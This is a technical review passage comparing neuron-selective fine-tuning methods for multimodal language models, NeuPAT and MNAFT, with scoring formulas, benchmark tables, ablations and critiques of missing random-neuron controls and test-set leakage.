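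Choi and colleagues attribute the loss to attention rather than to feed-forward neurons. Language models direct much of their attention to a position near the start of the input, and image training can weaken this pattern. If this weakening is the main cause, protecting neurons can prevent only part of the loss.

Developers often mix text-only samples into the training data to limit the damage. Using image data with more language in it seems to help less. In *LinguDistill* (2026), a small model trained only on language-heavy image data scored just 0.9% higher on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, than one trained on the full mixture.

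### How NeuPAT assigns roles

NeuPAT assigns each feed-forward neuron a role after alignment, before instruction tuning begins:

1. It runs the model on 2,048 text prompts and 2,048 questions about pictures. The text prompts include code, maths and general instructions. The picture questions come from the instruction-tuning data.
2. It gives each neuron a text score and an image score, one from each set. The score is ‖w‖ × √(mean of h²), where h is the neuron's activation at one token and ‖w‖ is the length of its row of W₂.
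3. In each layer, it ranks the neurons by text score and selects the smallest group that accounts for at least 80% of the layer's total. It does the same with the image scores.
4. It combines the two selections into four roles, each with its own update rule.

| Role | Selected by text score | Selected by image score | Approximate share of neurons | Update rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-associated | Yes | No | 20% | Frozen |
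| Multimodal-adaptive | No | Yes | 20% | Trained freely |
| Shared | Yes | Yes | 45% | Trained with a penalty for change |
| Reserve | No | No | 15% | Trained freely |

Suppose a layer has five neurons, A to E, with text scores of 45, 35, 8, 7 and 5 and image scores of 10, 40, 42, 5 and 3. A and B account for 80% of the total text score, and B and C account for 82% of the total image score. A is therefore language-associated, B is shared, C is multimodal-adaptive, and D and E are reserve neurons.

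For each shared neuron, NeuPAT adds this penalty to the training loss:

0.1 × ‖W_in − W_in⁰‖² + 0.1 × (1 − cos(w, w⁰))

W_in contains the neuron's input weights, w is its row of output weights in W₂, and the superscript 0 marks their values before instruction tuning. The first term keeps the input weights close to their original values, so the neuron keeps responding to similar inputs. The second term lets w grow or shrink but penalises changes in its direction.

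The size of the shared group is weak evidence about how the model works. Each selection contains about 65% of the neurons, so two unrelated selections would share about 42% of all neurons by chance, close to the 45% that Jin and colleagues found.

### Where the roles and the four types differ

Each role resembles one of the types of Xu and colleagues, but the two methods can disagree about the same neuron.

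| NeuPAT role | Closest type | A neuron that has the role but not the type |
|---|---|---|
| Language-associated | Text | Fires on computer code but not on descriptions of everyday pictures, so Xu and colleagues would call it unknown |
| Multimodal-adaptive | Visual | Fires on the typical wording of questions about pictures but on no image patch |
| Shared | Multi-modal | Fires on common words, which occur in both sets of prompts, but on no image patch |
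| Reserve | Unknown | Fires strongly on giraffes and almost nothing else, so its average is low but its strongest responses are clearly visual |

The second and third mismatches arise because NeuPAT calculates the image score over all the tokens in a picture question, including the words, so a neuron can get a high image score without ever responding to an image. Calculating the score on visual tokens alone would bring the roles closer to the types.

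NeuPAT also has no category for unclear cases. If a neuron's image score is too low for selection, NeuPAT freezes the neuron when its text score is just above the cut-off and leaves it completely free when the score is just below. When Jin and colleagues varied the number of prompts from 512 to 4,096, average text performance changed by only about half a point. This shows that the final performance is stable, but many neurons could still have changed roles.

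### NeuPAT's results

The table compares NeuPAT with other ways of tuning Qwen3-4B. WINGS adds separate modules for visual and text input to the attention layers.

| Method | Average on 11 text benchmarks | Average on 5 image benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Original text model | 48.99 | – |
| Full fine-tuning | 43.92 | 60.98 |
| LoRA | 45.82 | 58.07 |
| WINGS | 46.22 | 62.17 |
| NeuPAT | 49.06 | 61.05 |

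NeuPAT restored the average text score to its original level and did as well on images as full fine-tuning. Scores on individual tasks did not always recover. The MATH-500 score, for example, reached 56.4, which is 8.2 points below the original model's score.

Jin and colleagues repeated the comparison with full fine-tuning on five other backbones from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. NeuPAT regained between 80% (Qwen2.5-7B) and 111% (Qwen2.5-14B) of the lost text score. The mean over all six backbones is 94.5%, the figure in the abstract. Image scores stayed about the same for most backbones. With Llama 3.1 8B, the image average rose by 3.3 points, but entirely because of RealWorldQA, where the fully tuned model had scored unusually badly. The average over the other four image benchmarks fell by about 0.5 points.

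LoRA did worse than NeuPAT on both text and images, but the paper reports only one LoRA configuration, with rank 32. Lu and colleagues found in 2023 that a poor choice of learning rate and scaling factor could lower a LoRA model's score by several points, so better settings might narrow the gap. The comparison also leaves out the usual remedy of adding text-only samples to the training data.

### Do the right neurons matter?

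Freezing about 20% of the neurons and restraining another 45% would limit the damage whichever neurons were chosen. As a control, Jin and colleagues therefore kept the size of each group but assigned the roles at random. They also changed the rule for one role at a time and tried a single rule for all neurons.

| Version | Text average | Image average |
|---|---|---|
| NeuPAT | 49.06 | 61.05 |
| Random roles | 46.84 | 59.92 |
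| All neurons frozen | 49.48 | 58.61 |
| Penalty on all neurons | 47.85 | 59.77 |
| Language-associated neurons trained freely | 47.11 | 60.92 |
| Multimodal-adaptive neurons also frozen | 48.38 | 59.59 |
| Shared neurons trained freely | 47.17 | 60.87 |
| Shared neurons frozen | 49.06 | 60.01 |

Assigning neuron roles at random regained 2.9 of the 5.1 points that full fine-tuning had lost on text, so more than half of NeuPAT's text gain does not depend on choosing the right neurons. Most of NeuPAT's remaining advantage over random roles comes from two benchmarks, bAbI and DROP. On the other nine, full fine-tuning averages 52.3, random roles 56.0 and NeuPAT 57.0. Unlike NeuPAT, however, random roles lowered the image average by about a point compared with full fine-tuning.

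The best evidence for the neurons' roles comes from freezing two groups of about the same size. Freezing the language-associated neurons raised the text average by about 2 points and did not lower the image average. Also freezing the multimodal-adaptive neurons lowered the image average by about 1.5 points and did not raise the text average further. Random groups should not differ in this way. But the paper reports no repeated training runs, so it is unclear how much these differences would vary by chance.

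The version with all neurons frozen had the highest text average in the table. This result is also relevant to Choi and colleagues' explanation. Text-only questions bypass the vision encoder and the connector, so freezing the whole backbone should have left the text scores the same as the original model's. Instead, BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, rose from 47.8 to 53.6, and MATH-500 fell from 64.6 to 61.2. Unless the evaluation was very noisy, other weights in the backbone must have changed, probably those in attention. If so, protecting the neurons was enough to keep the text average high even though attention could change. However, the benchmarks do not include IFEval, where changes to attention might do more damage.

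Aguilar (2026), in *What Should We Freeze?*, found no clear benefit from a very similar score, which also multiplies the length of a neuron's output weights by its typical activation. Aguilar taught text models 150 invented facts and measured how well they kept their old abilities. With 40% of neurons frozen, models kept about as much of those abilities when the neurons were chosen by score as when they were chosen at random. NeuPAT may do better because it freezes only neurons that matter for text but not for images, rather than all those that contribute most.

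A different score, which estimates how much changing each weight would disturb the output, did help in Aguilar's tests. On Qwen3-1.7B, with attention frozen, old-task accuracy was 0.356. Freezing a random 35% of the feed-forward weights raised it to 0.426, and freezing the same number chosen by the score raised it to 0.502. These are averages over nine runs with different random seeds, and freezing the chosen weights worked better than freezing random ones in every run.

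NeuPAT lacks three useful controls. One would reverse the roles, freezing the multimodal-adaptive neurons and training the language-associated ones. If the original roles are right, this should do worse than assigning roles at random, on both text and images.

Another control would shuffle the "text" and "image" labels among the prompts before calculating the scores. The two rankings would then be almost identical, so nearly every neuron would be shared or reserve. Comparing this version with NeuPAT would show whether the difference between modalities matters, or only how active a neuron is overall.

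The third would apply the update rules to whole layers. Palacios and colleagues found that tuning only the middle layers worked about as well as full fine-tuning, so choosing layers might achieve much of what NeuPAT does by choosing neurons. The closest test in the NeuPAT paper selects the same proportion of neurons in every layer. It scored 47.75 on text and 60.26 on images, so adapting the proportion to each layer seems to help.

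### MNAFT and the translation of text in images

*MNAFT* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) trains selected neurons for translating text in pictures, such as the writing on a product's packaging. Most of its experiments use Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which can already process images. Although the name stands for "modality neuron-aware fine-tuning", the method sorts neurons by language rather than by modality, and it includes neurons in the vision encoder. Its groups therefore don't match any of Xu and colleagues' four types.

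The importance of a neuron for a translation task is the average of |h × ∂L/∂h|. Here h is the neuron's activation and L is the model's error on the correct translation. The derivative ∂L/∂h measures how quickly the error changes with the activation, so the product estimates how much the error would change if the neuron were set to zero. The method then works in four steps:

1. It scores the neurons on each task, using instructions to read or translate the text in a picture.
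2. It combines the scores for each layer and keeps the most important layers of the encoder and the backbone.
3. It ranks the neurons in those layers and measures how much each one's importance varies between tasks. Neurons with low variation count as language-agnostic and those with high variation as language-specific.
4. For each pair of languages, it trains the language-agnostic neurons and the neurons specific to that pair. It freezes everything else.

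The paper claims that this preserves the general knowledge in the language-agnostic neurons, but the update rule trains them without constraint. NeuPAT instead penalises changes to neurons that serve both text and images. *LLaVA-NeuMT* (2025), an earlier method for multimodal translation, also selects both layers and neurons.

Li and colleagues trained on 100,000 samples for each task and tested on 100. The table shows METEOR and BLEU, two measures of how closely a translation matches a reference. METEOR also gives credit for synonyms.

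| Dataset and languages | Full fine-tuning (METEOR / BLEU) | LoRA (METEOR / BLEU) | MNAFT (METEOR / BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECOIT, Chinese to English | 68.5 / 51.4 | 62.2 / 45.7 | 75.1 / 54.6 |
| IIMT, German to English | 54.6 / 36.5 | 56.9 / 38.4 | 67.9 / 38.0 |
| IIMT, French to English | 59.9 / 42.3 | 60.5 / 44.5 | 67.0 / 45.0 |
| MIT-10M, German to English | 62.6 / 49.6 | 57.1 / 40.6 | 79.8 / 56.8 |
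| MIT-10M, English to German | 50.0 / 37.4 | 46.1 / 35.6 | 54.7 / 42.0 |
| OPUS-MIT-5M, English to Chinese | 65.5 / 50.3 | 66.7 / 51.8 | 75.2 / 60.7 |

MNAFT scored higher than full fine-tuning on every task, by an average of 9.8 points on METEOR and 4.9 on BLEU. LoRA had a slightly higher BLEU score than MNAFT on the German part of IIMT. MNAFT also trained faster, taking 7.0 hours on ECOIT compared with 9.2 for full fine-tuning and 8.6 for LoRA.

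These gains may be partly due to how Li and colleagues chose the neurons. They calculated importance on the same 100 samples later used for testing. They argue that this gives no unfair advantage because no weights change at that stage. But the importance score depends on the model's error relative to the correct translations, so the test answers affected the choice of neurons to train. Selecting neurons on part of the training data would avoid this problem.

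The paper compares different groups of neurons on two datasets. The scores are METEOR.

| What the researchers trained | OPUS-MIT-5M | ECOIT |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups of neurons (MNAFT) | 75.2 | 75.1 |
| Language-specific neurons only | 66.5 | 61.7 |
| Language-agnostic neurons only | 65.9 | 51.8 |
| Whole layers, without selecting neurons | 67.2 | 61.6 |

Training only selected neurons within layers did much better than training whole layers, so the choice of layers can't explain the gains. The whole-layer version probably trained only the layers that MNAFT selects, since training every layer should have scored about the same as full fine-tuning, which got 68.5 on ECOIT.

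The MNAFT experiments include no test with randomly chosen neurons. This is a serious gap because training fewer weights can prevent overfitting, whichever weights they are. In *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning* (2024), training a small random set of weights in text models worked about as well as established efficient methods. Very small sets needed much higher learning rates, so a fair comparison between MNAFT and a random control would require tuning the learning rate separately for each version.

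A study of text models suggests that the random-neuron control could change the conclusion. *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025) reports that fine-tuning language-specific neurons did not improve performance and that fine-tuning random neurons gave similar results. Other researchers already include this control. For example, *Neuron-Guided Fine-Tuning* (2026) lists random selection among the methods it compares.

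### Do the roles last through training?

Both methods assign neuron roles once, before training, and neither paper classifies the neurons again afterwards. A frozen neuron's role can still change because its input changes, and NeuPAT also trains the vision encoder and connector during instruction tuning.

Aguilar measured how quickly such a selection goes out of date in text models. After 40 passes through the training data, the weights chosen using the score that estimates disturbance to the output had a Jaccard overlap of about 0.75 with those chosen earlier. For a score based on gradients, the overlap was about 0.5. Both scores rank single weights rather than neurons, so NeuPAT's roles might be either more or less stable than these selections.

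MNAFT's plots of neuron activity can't be used to answer the question either. They show that the activity of language-specific neurons forms separate clusters for different translation tasks. But these neurons were selected because their importance varied between tasks, so some separation is to be expected.

A researcher could test whether NeuPAT's roles stay the same after tuning by running the same 4,096 prompts through the tuned model and assigning the roles again. Comparing the roles assigned from two halves of the prompts would give an estimate of how many change by chance. If many multimodal-adaptive neurons had become shared, for example, the model would now be using them for text too, and the original roles would be a poor guide for a second round of tuning.

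Removing the language-associated neurons before and after tuning would also show whether the model still depends on the neurons that NeuPAT protected.
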